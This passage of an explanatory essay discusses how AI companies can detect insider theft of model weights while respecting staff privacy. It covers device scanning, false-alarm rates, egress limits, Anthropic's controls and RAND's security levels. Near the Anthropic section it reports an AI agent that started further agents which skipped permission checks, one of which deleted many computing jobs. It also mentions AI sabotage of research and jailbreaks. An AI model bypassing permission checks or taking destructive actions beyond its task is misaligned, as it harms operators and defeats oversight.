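This mainly protects staff against curious analysts and intruders on the central server. An employer that no longer wants to honour the arrangement can still add a union leaflet to the list, or replace the agent with one that uploads everything.

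### The debate over scanning on devices

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to look for known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones before the phones uploaded them to iCloud. The system used a perceptual hash, which, unlike an exact fingerprint, stays the same when someone resizes a picture or changes it slightly. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the case against it.

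Apple had tried to limit what it could learn. An image could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in two different jurisdictions had both supplied it. Only Apple's server could detect matches, and secret sharing prevented it from doing so until a device had 30. The server would then run a second check, and an Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies before anyone told the authorities.

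Abelson and colleagues, 14 specialists in computer security, concluded that even this design was unsafe. They argue that end-to-end encryption means little if software has already searched the message. They regard the scanning as automated bulk interception because it covers everyone, without a warrant or any suspicion. It could also search notes and photographs that the owner never meant to send.

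Much of their case is about who could change the system later. A government could demand that Apple search for pictures of protests, lower the threshold, or scan text as well. Apple had already given way to governments on other matters, such as by moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company. Requiring images to appear on lists from two jurisdictions would not help if two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, supplied the same list. Outsiders could not easily check the list either, because possessing the images is illegal.

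They also doubted that scanning would work against people who wanted to defeat it. Researchers extracted a version of Apple's hash function from an iPhone, and within 48 hours of its publication others had made harmless pictures that matched a chosen fingerprint. In a separate study of perceptual hashing, small changes prevented a match for 99.9 per cent of the images tested. Scanning software can itself be a security risk. Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for all new PCs in 2009, had a flaw that let any website its users visited take control of their computers.

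The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which discourages the police from using one without good reason. Scanning software makes searches cheap, and Abelson and colleagues also fear that the law would then be the only limit on them.

Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to add other material, and that the threshold and human review would catch mistakes. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, argued that scanning on devices could be safe in many situations and that critics should assess particular designs. Apple dropped its plan that December and later gave reasons close to its critics'. The two sides agree on most of the technical facts but disagree about whether promises, audits and divided control can bind whoever sends out the software updates.

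*Bugs in our Pockets* is about personal devices. Abelson and colleagues judge a system by whether people use it as a private space, and people use a work laptop mainly for work. Their objection that the device spies on its owner does not apply, because the employer owns the laptop and staff know, or should know, that it is managed. Their objection about scale is also weaker for a single company. At one false alarm per thousand messages, a service that carries billions of messages a day would have millions of false alarms to review daily, but a company with 2,000 employees could review its own. But a personal messaging account on the laptop is still a private space, and the friends who write to it have not accepted the employer's rules.

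The risk that the list will grow is arguably worse at work, where the employer chooses the list, runs the software, reviews the matches and disciplines the employee. Apple, by contrast, would have been a separate company that could refuse a government's demand. The employer could copy part of Apple's design by requiring both the security team and the works council to approve each new entry, but it would have to show the council enough about each file for the council to judge whether it belongs on the list.

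The objection about security applies in full. Scanning software with deep access to an operating system can copy files and record passwords, and an AI company would install it on the laptops of people who can reach the weights. Whoever controls the software's updates could use it to steal the weights. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Encrochat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over its update server and sent users a doctored version that made their messages easy to intercept. An AI company would be wise to require two people to approve each update to its monitoring software, as it does for access to the weights.

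On an employee's own phone, nearly all the original objections stand.

### Inspecting encrypted traffic

TLS inspection leaves everyone's webmail readable at the company gateway. Two research systems try to check the traffic while it stays encrypted.

In BlindBox, which Justine Sherry and colleagues presented in 2015, the sender's software splits traffic into short pieces, usually words, and encrypts each one separately alongside the normal encrypted connection. The gateway holds a list of suspicious words, encrypted under the same key through a procedure that doesn't reveal the key to the gateway. It can detect when an encrypted piece matches an entry on the list, but it cannot read the other pieces. In another mode, a match also gives the gateway the key to the whole connection. One listed project name in an email would then expose everything else sent over that connection, including unrelated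 messages.

Setting up a BlindBox connection with about 3,000 rules took roughly a minute and a half, which is tolerable for a connection that lasts all day but not for opening a web page. BlindBox also assumes that at least one end of the connection is honest, because the receiver checks that the encrypted pieces match the real traffic. That assumption is reasonable when the aim is to protect an innocent user from attack, but it may well fail when an employee is sending stolen files to an accomplice.

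*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, published by Paul Grubbs and colleagues in 2022, describes a scheme in which the laptop sends the gateway a zero-knowledge proof along with its encrypted traffic. The proof shows that a statement is true, such as "this request does not ask for a website on the blocked list", without revealing anything else. The gateway lets the traffic through if the proof is valid, but cannot see which site the employee requested. The scheme requires no changes to websites.

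In the main test, which filtered requests to look up website addresses, the gateway took 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof, but the laptop took several seconds to produce one. Other uses took tens of seconds. The gateway never receives the content or a key, so it cannot read the traffic later. The company can still change the policy, however, and a policy that allowed only three websites would reveal a good deal about where people went.

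Neither system would let a gateway check what employees write in an ordinary end-to-end encrypted messenger, because both work only on the outer layer of encryption. For that, the messenger's developer would have to build the check into the app, which would raise the same dispute as scanning on devices.

### Analysing logs without reading them

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it cannot read. In one common form, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Each system that holds the weights could encrypt the amount of data each person transfers, and a central server could add up a month of these figures without seeing any of them. Someone with the key would decrypt only the monthly total for each person. This could reveal slow copying while hiding how much a person transferred on any particular night.

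Whoever holds the key can also decrypt the daily figures if they obtain them. The company could use secret sharing to split the key between, say, the head of security and an employee representative, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. Computing sums takes fairly little computation and network traffic, but more complicated detection takes much more. In *ENTENTE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ruled out heavy cryptographic methods for their intrusion detector for this reason.

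Searchable indexes let investigators find records in an encrypted log. The system described by Zimmer and colleagues stores a row of bits with each record and uses a secret key to determine which bits to switch on for each word. Someone with the key can search for every record that mentions a particular file without revealing the file's name to the server, which compares the bits. With ten bits per word, about one unrelated record in 1,000 matches by accident.

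Zimmer and colleagues use these accidental matches to hide what the investigator is looking for. If the query contains only five of the ten bits, about one in 32 unrelated records also matches, so the server cannot identify which result mattered. However, the investigator also sees more unrelated records, which reduces the privacy of the people in them.

Xu and colleagues avoid collecting the logs centrally by using federated learning, in which each office trains a detector on its own network logs and sends only the adjusted model to a central server. The server combines the models and returns the result. An AI company with staff in Germany and California could use this to keep German logs in Germany. On one of three public datasets, the shared detector did better than one trained on all the logs together. On another, which contained only a few hundred simulated attacks, precision was low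 in one of the two setups tested.

The method hides the raw logs from headquarters but not from the local office. Headquarters may also be able to infer some information from the models, such as whether two employees communicate. Xu and colleagues take this risk seriously, but their analysis of it is preliminary. They also tested whether an office under an attacker's control could corrupt the shared detector, and in one test kept the attacker's success rate below 10 per cent. The simulated attackers were intruders moving from machine to machine, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would catch an employee who uses their own access.

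### An automated reviewer

A company could have software process every message and screen on a work laptop, but report to people only events from a short list, such as "describes an unreleased training method". Unlike most of the methods above, the software could recognise a secret that someone had reworded.

Data loss prevention rules that search for a phrase are simple automated reviewers. They have existed for years, and they make crude mistakes. Europol has searched for criminal messages with a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that such a list, if applied to everybody's devices, would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A language model should do better than a word list because it can take context into account. But it can misread a joke or a hypothetical, and the text it reads may contain instructions meant to mislead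 it.

The strength of the protection depends on how much information the reviewer can send. If it is allowed to send only one of eight codes per employee each hour, it can report 3 bits an hour about each person, or 24 bits in an eight-hour day. A 2 KB description of a training method is 16,000 bits. An intruder who took over the reviewer would need more than 600 working days to leak that text through one employee's codes, or some months if they compressed it first.

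The same limit protects employees much less. A single bit is enough to reveal whether someone is pregnant or looking for another job. A manager who could redefine one of the eight codes to mean "is discussing a union" could learn that without exceeding the limit. Employees therefore need control over the definitions more than a limit on the amount of data. A company could share control of the reviewer's instructions with the works council and run the reviewer on hardware that can prove which program it is running. Signal has used such hardware to match people's contacts without seeing their address books.

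Abelson and colleagues argue that having software read people's messages can harm their privacy even if no person sees them, and the GDPR counts automated analysis as processing of personal data. Staff who know that software reads every message they send to a doctor may write less freely. But an employee whose laptop is already under full screen recording would be better off if software, rather than analysts, reviewed the recordings.

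An investigator cannot act fairly on an alert that contains only a code, and an employee accused of leaking a secret needs to see the passage in order to answer. The company therefore has to keep the flagged text, which anyone with access to the store can read. If the company deletes all other text immediately, a false alarm exposes only that passage. Keeping the rest in case an investigator wants context would create the same archive as a screen recorder.

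## Why rare theft produces many false alarms

Thieves are so rare among a company's staff that any search for them will produce many false alarms. If a search wrongly flags even 1 per cent of honest staff, those people will usually outnumber the thieves.

### From the base rate to the chance of guilt

The base rate, b, is the share of people who are thieves before anybody runs a test. The detection rate, d, is the share of thieves that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent people that it flags. Out of N employees, the detector correctly flags N × b × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the chance that a flagged person is a thief:

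b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The number of employees cancels out. Researchers call the result the detector's precision, although it also depends on the base rate of theft.

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, two of whom are thieves, and a detector that flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 1.8 thieves and about 30 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 1 in 18 chance of being a thief, compared with 1 in 1,500 before the flag. That increase may justify checking a log of the person's file transfers, but hardly reading their messages.

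Catching more thieves would barely improve precision. It would rise only to about 6.3 per cent if the detector never missed a thief, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to nearly 38 per cent. Differential privacy makes that reduction harder because it ties the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. These figures also assume two thieves, and in a year with no theft every flag would be a false alarm.

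Companies usually run such software continuously, which gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per person per day, the same company would get three false alarms a day, or about 750 in a year of 250 working days. If the errors fell at random, the detector would flag more than a fifth of the honest staff at least once a year. In practice the errors probably fall on fewer people, whose work looks unusual week after week.

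In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99 per cent accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks a day, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Axelsson found no similar experiments with security staff, but concluded that false alarms, more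 than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be.

A detector's precision can therefore change greatly from one population to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with software that looks for economic announcements in price data. None of its detections were false on a set of dates that all had a real announcement, but 82 per cent were false on another set where only about one date in ten had one.

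### The CERT datasets

Companies rarely publish records of their employees' behaviour, so researchers mostly test insider-threat detectors on simulated records. The most widely used are the CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData produced for a US defence research programme. They simulate about 500 days of logins, web browsing, emails, file activity and removable drive use at a large organisation, and include personality scores for each fictional employee.

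*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, which has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 users, or one in 14. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has five among 4,000, or one in 800. The paper calls the result a "performance bubble", in which detectors do well because malicious insiders are unrealistically common. It also found that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one malicious insider, or how long detection takes.

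The five insiders in version 6.2 each follow a different script:

- One logs in after hours, uses removable drives and uploads data to WikiLeaks.
- Another looks for work with competitors and takes data on a USB stick.
- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password with a keystroke logger and sends an alarming mass email.
- Someone searches for files on another person's computer and emails them home over three months.
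- An employee affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

Copying terabytes of weights from a server would look different from all of these. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data has no workplace chat, project tickets or discussions of code changes, and no thefts in which someone gathers files in one place before taking them out.

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the CERT data, explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) that they had no comparable real records and chose most of the settings ad hoc. The data can be used to test whether software correctly finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be thieves. It was also much cleaner than the real data the programme later used. Real employees behave less predictably, which is why Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues suspect in *Facade* (2024) that tests on CERT data understate false alarms.

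A more realistic design uses real users' records for the innocent behaviour. For *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (2014), Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote fictional crime stories, chose real users whose jobs matched the characters, and added the crimes to those users' records. Researchers must still guess how a thief would behave, and they need access to real people's monitoring data.

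### Recent results

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a neural network on the normal behaviour of CERT users, then flagged people whose activity it could not reproduce well. On a test set that combined three versions of the data, the setup they highlight was 96.61 per cent accurate, catching 99.43 per cent of insiders and flagging 5.71 per cent of innocent users. However, 174 of the 384 people in that set were insiders. On a set with five insiders among 125 people, a similar setup caught all five but also flagged seven innocent people, so only 42 per cent of its flags were right. At the company with 3,000 staff and two thieves, the rates from the larger set would produce about 171 false alarms, and only about 1 per cent of flags would be right.

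Kausar, Muallem and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by requiring more than one kind of evidence (*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, 2026). They tested this on 252 users from CERT version 4.2, a synthetic dataset that their paper mistakenly describes as real company data. A simpler detector found every insider but raised nearly 80 false alarms a day. The stricter one raised 6.32 a day and found 81 per cent of insiders, and 58 per cent of the people it flagged were insiders. But the 252 users appear to include all 70 of the dataset's insiders, more than a quarter of the sample. At the same rate of false alarms per user, a company of 3,000 would still have about 75 a day.

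Scores can also fall sharply from one test dataset to another. *HIDBench* (2026) measures how well language models detect intrusions from computer logs. The models' average precision fell between two editions of a test from the US defence research agency DARPA, from 84 to 24 per cent on one part of the data and from 78 to 7 per cent on another.

Fewer results come from real use. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft detector and judged about 80 per cent of them correct. The detector looks for attacks in general, not specifically for theft by employees. It raised alerts in 15 per cent of the incidents it investigated, so it probably starts with cases that already look suspicious, where the base rate is much higher than among ordinary staff. Customers also chose which alerts to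 grade.

The most relevant test took place at Google, which has used its detector Facade since 2018. Facade represents each file, database or internal website by the people who have previously opened it, and each employee by their job and colleagues, based on shared meetings, code reviews and managers. It gives an action a high suspicion score when the employee is a poor match for the resource they open, such as when an engineer opens plans that only a distant hardware team normally reads. The developers had too few real thefts to train Facade on, so they created artificial suspicious events by pairing one employee's actions with another employee's profile.

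Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four scenarios was to find AI research secrets, including model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated whom Facade would have ranked highest among more than 100,000 staff. If analysts had investigated ten people a day for ten working days, they would have reached three or four of the 15 volunteers. About 96 of the 100 investigations would have been of people who were not in the exercise. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise an attacker as soon as they look at one.

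This is good performance for such a large company, and Facade achieves it without reading the contents of files or monitoring personal accounts, general web browsing or private meetings. But the volunteers viewed information without removing any, so the test provides little evidence about whether Facade can detect a transfer. Facade also cannot detect employees who misuse files directly related to their own work, so it could miss a researcher who trains a model and then steals its weights.

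### What reduces false alarms

The table applies the earlier formula to four alternatives at the company with 3,000 staff. All the rates are illustrative.

| Method | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, all staff | 1.8 | 30 | 6% |
| Same detector, only the 50 people with access to the weights | 1.8 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Two independent signals, both required | 1.6 | 0.3 | 84% |
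| Two signals that often occur together, both required | 1.6 | 9 | 15% |
| A decoy file that 30% of thieves and 0.01% of other staff open | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |

Monitoring only the 50 people who can reach the weights helps because it raises the base rate, and it leaves the other 2,950 employees unmonitored. The figures in this row depend on two assumptions: that both thieves are in the group or have hijacked accounts that belong to it, and that the detector's error rates are no higher than before. The second is optimistic because research work is irregular. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, precision within the group would fall to about 43 per cent, which is still far better than 6 per cent.

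Combining signals works well only if innocent people seldom set off both. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of staff and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same person in only 0.01 per cent of cases. But someone who joins a new project may open unfamiliar files and work late in the same week. The fourth row of the table assumes that 30 per cent of the innocent people who set off one signal also set off the other, which removes most of the benefit. Unusual file access and unapproved transfers are probably closer to independent than two measures of working hours.

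Different signals can also reveal different kinds of theft. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) compared detectors that each used only one type of signal: the text people wrote, its emotional tone, the order of their actions, or their links to other people and resources. Each detector missed some kinds of threat or performed poorly overall. This gives an employer that wants to protect privacy a reason to combine several records of actions before it considers reading messages.

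But waiting for more evidence delays detection. In a separate simulation by Kausar and colleagues, the stricter detector took more than twice as long as the simplest one to confirm an insider. A thief might finish copying before the second signal appears, so the researchers recommend blocking the riskiest actions immediately and using the stricter detector for investigations.

Decoy files look valuable, but nobody needs them for their work. An AI company might store a file that appears to hold the weights of an unreleased model and log every attempt to open it. The log records almost nothing about people who leave the file alone. False alarms can still occur if backup software or a curious employee opens the file. Glasser and Lindauer included decoys in the CERT data and based people's behavior around them on a published study of people using someone else's account. Such people are more likely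 to open a decoy because they do not know which files are real. An employee who knows where the weights are does not need to search, so decoys probably work better against account hijackers than against trusted researchers.

A company can also write rules that flag forbidden acts instead of unusual ones. For example, it might forbid copying weights to a server outside the protected environment without a second person's approval. An alert then means that somebody appears to have broken the rule, and an analyst can check whether the approval exists. The employee may have made an honest mistake, but the analyst does not have to judge whether their behaviour was normal. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, rules aimed at specific known behaviour can have excellent precision and catch most of what they target.

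Such rules miss anything their writers did not foresee. In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, some rule-based detectors came close to the low false-alarm rate he wanted, while detectors of unusual behaviour mostly fell far short. But the rule-based detectors were far less likely to catch new attacks than known ones. Google uses both kinds of detection, and an AI company could reasonably do the same, provided that it investigates rule violations faster and more closely than a week of unusual behaviour.

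### The cost to the employee

Each false alarm takes some privacy from an innocent employee, even if an analyst dismisses it in minutes. To judge whether the employee had a reason to open a file, the analyst may look at their role, team, projects and recent activity. If these do not explain the access, investigators may read private messages, which also reduces the privacy of the other people who wrote them. The company may also suspend the employee's access to the weights, which could stop a researcher's work, and colleagues may notice the suspension. Even after the company clears the employee, a record of the investigation could make the next alert about them look more serious.

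Kantchelian and colleagues discuss false alarms mainly as a burden on analysts and do not measure these effects on staff. A company could limit these effects by having analysts first check transfer logs with names replaced by codes, and delete the case file when they find an innocent explanation. If analysts could dismiss nine in ten of 750 yearly false alarms this way, about 75 would still lead to a closer look at a named person.

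False alarms are also likely to affect some employees more than others. People who change teams often, or who work at night because they care for a child or have trouble sleeping, may look unusual without doing anything wrong. Google checks whether certain categories of employee appear too often in Facade's results. By contrast, Jurišić and Tomičić report that some researchers have used the personality scores in the CERT data to adjust how suspicious each person looks. An employer that did the same would investigate some people partly because of their temperament.

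## What the size of model weights makes detectable

A company can measure how much data leaves its servers without having software judge whether an employee's behaviour is normal, a judgement that will often be wrong. Model weights take up terabytes, and only the systems that train, study or run the model need a copy. A transfer of that size to anywhere else therefore stands out in the metadata, even if the thief encrypts the weights first.

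The company can take the measurement on the few network links that connect the servers holding the weights to the outside world, rather than on the laptops where researchers write private messages.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection in about 27 minutes, quite possibly before anyone had read an alert.

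Now suppose the company allows no more than 50 GB a day to leave the environment that holds the weights. This cap, an egress limit, works out at an average of 4.6 megabits per second, roughly enough for one high-definition video stream. The copy now takes

10¹² weights × 2 bytes ÷ 50 GB a day = 40 days.

Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. At half a byte per weight, the same model is 500 GB and would take 10 days to copy.

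| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 50 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 40 days |
| A trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 10 days |
| 8 billion weights, half a byte each | 4 GB | 3 seconds | 2 hours |
| A page describing a training method | 2 KB | At once | At once |

The limit on outbound data does little to protect small models and nothing to protect a page of text. A limit of 50 GB a day would allow 25 million such pages through.

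The delay in copying a large model gives staff more chances to notice the theft. Suppose a daily review of outgoing traffic has a 10 per cent chance of spotting it. If the chances on different days are independent, the company has about a 98.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of detecting a 40-day copy before it is complete, and a 65 per cent chance for a 10-day copy. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a reviewer who accepts a transfer as routine on Monday will probably accept the same transfer on Tuesday. Running totals help, since 800 GB sent to one destination over 16 days is harder to explain than 50 GB sent in one day.

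A patient thief could stay well below the limit. At 5 GB a day, 2 TB would take 400 days, and the thief might lose access before then.

Legitimate traffic makes the limit harder to set. A company that runs its models on other firms' clouds has to send them full copies of the weights, so it needs a list of approved transfers to compare with the log. The answers it sends to customers are a larger problem. If the company sends out 500 billion words a day at about six bytes a word, that is 3 TB, more than the whole model. It cannot cap answers at 50 GB, so it has to handle them separately and apply the strict limit to everything else.

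Research on compression suggests that a thief may be able to shrink weights further than the developer does, so the stored size is only an upper bound on how much data the thief has to take out. Research on leakage through a model's outputs suggests that checking those outputs can slow bulk theft but does not stop small secrets from leaking. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether its models' outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company said it wanted to ensure that nothing had tampered with the output.

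An egress limit has to cover the whole environment, because if it applied to each employee separately, ten people working together could finish the 40-day copy in four days. The limit also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the company needs to encrypt stored weights and guard its data centres too.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic has published more detail about such measures than most developers, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's egress limits as preliminary and gives no figure. The company expects to lower the limits until even an attacker who controlled much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. To set them, staff also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which improved their ability to detect other problems.

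According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program on a cluster can reach only destinations that someone has allowed. An attempt to reach any other destination alerts security staff before much data has left.

Two-party authorisation controls who can access the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has hijacked one account, or an employee acting alone, therefore needs a second person's approval. The process also creates a short list of the times anyone had access, which investigators can compare with the transfer log.

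The approver has to take each request seriously, which may be difficult when nearly all are legitimate. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes this problem in a related setting. The company's AI coding agent often asks staff to approve a command before running it. Their reviews appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because staff so rarely saw a malicious one. Requests for access to weights are rarer and more serious, so people may read them more carefully, but Anthropic has published no test of this.

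The third main control, software allowlisting, lets only approved programs run on staff devices. Anthropic says that allowlisting and its endpoint detection software together block less sophisticated malicious programs. Allowlisting is more useful against someone trying to hijack a laptop than against a researcher who can steal the weights with approved programs.

The February report lists seven more controls:

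- hardware keys for logging in
- a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights
- restrictions that prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between parts of the network
- central logging with automated alerts
- rejection of sensitive commands that come from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid

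Nine of the ten controls work without reading anything private that an employee writes. Central logging may be the exception, depending on which logs the company collects. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic also described decoys that include fake model weights.

The main drawbacks of these measures are the engineering time they take and the inconvenience they cause. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. As a result, fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data.

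Outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's next report, notes that the public version lists the same ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. It also describes an incident in which an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, which led staff to discover the unmonitored agents. The summary reports no theft of weights, but a thief would benefit from the same kind of gap, and an employee copying weights would have no reason to delete anything and so alert staff.

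Anthropic wants to close such gaps by keeping central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and having AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". The records would contain much of the company's research and, depending on what it counts as development activity, could be far more intrusive than a transfer log.

### RAND's security levels

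RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights matches five security levels to five kinds of attacker. Level 1 should stop an amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000. Level 2 should stop a professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, as well as criminal groups of about ten experts with several months and $1 million. Level 4 is meant to stop a leading state's ordinary operations, with about 100 people and $10 million. Level 5 is meant to stop that state's highest-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

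An egress limit depends on the company following RAND's advice to keep all copies of the weights in a few central places. If researchers keep copies on dozens of servers, the company has to measure traffic from every server, and many of them will send large files for legitimate reasons. If the copies are kept in only a few places, a large transfer from there to an unapproved destination is suspicious in itself.

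RAND also advises restricting how many people work with the weights directly. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights.

Another recommendation, confidential computing, deals with the moment when the weights are in use. Encryption normally protects files on a disk, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the hardware that even the administrator cannot read. The process works roughly as follows:

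1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. The processor starts the approved program in its protected area.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement that identifies the program.
4. The key system checks the statement and releases the key only if the program is the approved one.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only the model's answers.

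An insider could still steal the weights by getting a harmful change into the approved program, so other people have to review its code. The hardware may also have flaws. But confidential computing reduces the number of administrators the company has to trust, including those at a cloud provider, without monitoring them.

RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024 and thought companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. At the highest levels, the weights would have to stay in networks almost completely isolated from the internet. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was sceptical of achieving this within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not built matching physical protections. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

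### Which insiders each standard covers

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its more capable models. The main text includes "internal employees" among the attackers the standard should stop, but a footnote narrows this to "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process model weights. The standard does not aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

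The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition classes insiders as sophisticated or basic by their access, regardless of skill. An unskilled employee who can request the weights therefore counts as sophisticated. This means the exclusion covers the employees who could most easily copy the weights. Two-party authorisation and egress limits still apply to them, but Anthropic does not claim that these measures would be enough.

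An earlier version of the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the new standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company was committed at the time to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place, so a broader standard might have delayed the release.

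The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The standard was meant to address the danger that many people with only basic scientific training might use an unguarded model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, than to use stolen weights. It also argued that employees did not add much to the risk, because few of them could steal the weights. A second danger, that an AI system might sabotage research inside the company, did not generally depend on theft.

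The first argument has some force, but a company can fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, whereas it cannot recall weights that a thief has published. The argument about numbers is weaker, because one thief is enough and, as Nevo's calculation showed, even a small group of mostly trustworthy people may well contain one.

The best-documented public dispute concerned the staff of Anthropic's cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that weights can be no safer than the computers they run on. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post took to include teams at the companies that host its models. The post argued that such a team would probably succeed, which would put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. A commenter replying on Anthropic's behalf said the May 2025 change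 had put this threat out of scope. The post's author disagreed, and also thought executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could have a motive to attempt such a theft, which Anthropic doubted.

Neither side showed that a cloud provider had tried to steal anything, but the exchange shows why the footnote matters. The footnote's exclusion applies if a cloud administrator counts as an insider with access to the machines, but the protection promised in the main text applies if the administrator belongs to a rival's espionage team.

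Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in the version in force since 8 July it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Both Risk Reports it has published under the new policy say that these protections do not cover sophisticated insiders. In August the company added that no leading developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that ASL-3 is no longer adequate for Anthropic's current models, including an unreleased system whose theft would be "extremely bad".

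The new policy also makes much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of leading research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious staff with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic thinks AI could reach that point as early as 2027, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

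| Standard | Outside attackers it aims to stop | Insiders it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|
| RAND levels 1 and 2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | None specifically |
| RAND level 3 | Criminal groups | Employees and contractors, including those with authorised access |
| RAND levels 4 and 5 | Leading states | By implication, also insiders whom those states recruit or coerce |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Criminals, activists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks | Only people without access to systems that process weights |
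| Anthropic's advice to the industry, once AI can automate research | The strongest likely attackers, including states | Everyone, including the CEO |

By this comparison, Anthropic's published standard falls short of RAND's level 3 on insiders, although one 2026 estimate put the leading companies at roughly that level. The company's actual protection may be better than what it promises, but it may also get harder to maintain. The August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, predicts that theft will become more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of misusing or imitating its models, such as training a rival model on their answers.

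### Legal duties

Company policies like Anthropic's influenced legislation in California and the European Union, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

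A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must state which attackers its protections are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code's measures for protecting unreleased weights include a register of every device and location that holds weights, access controls with logs, encryption, and background checks on people who could obtain access. The company can instead use other measures that achieve the same aim. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the theft of weights, normally within five days of learning of it. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.

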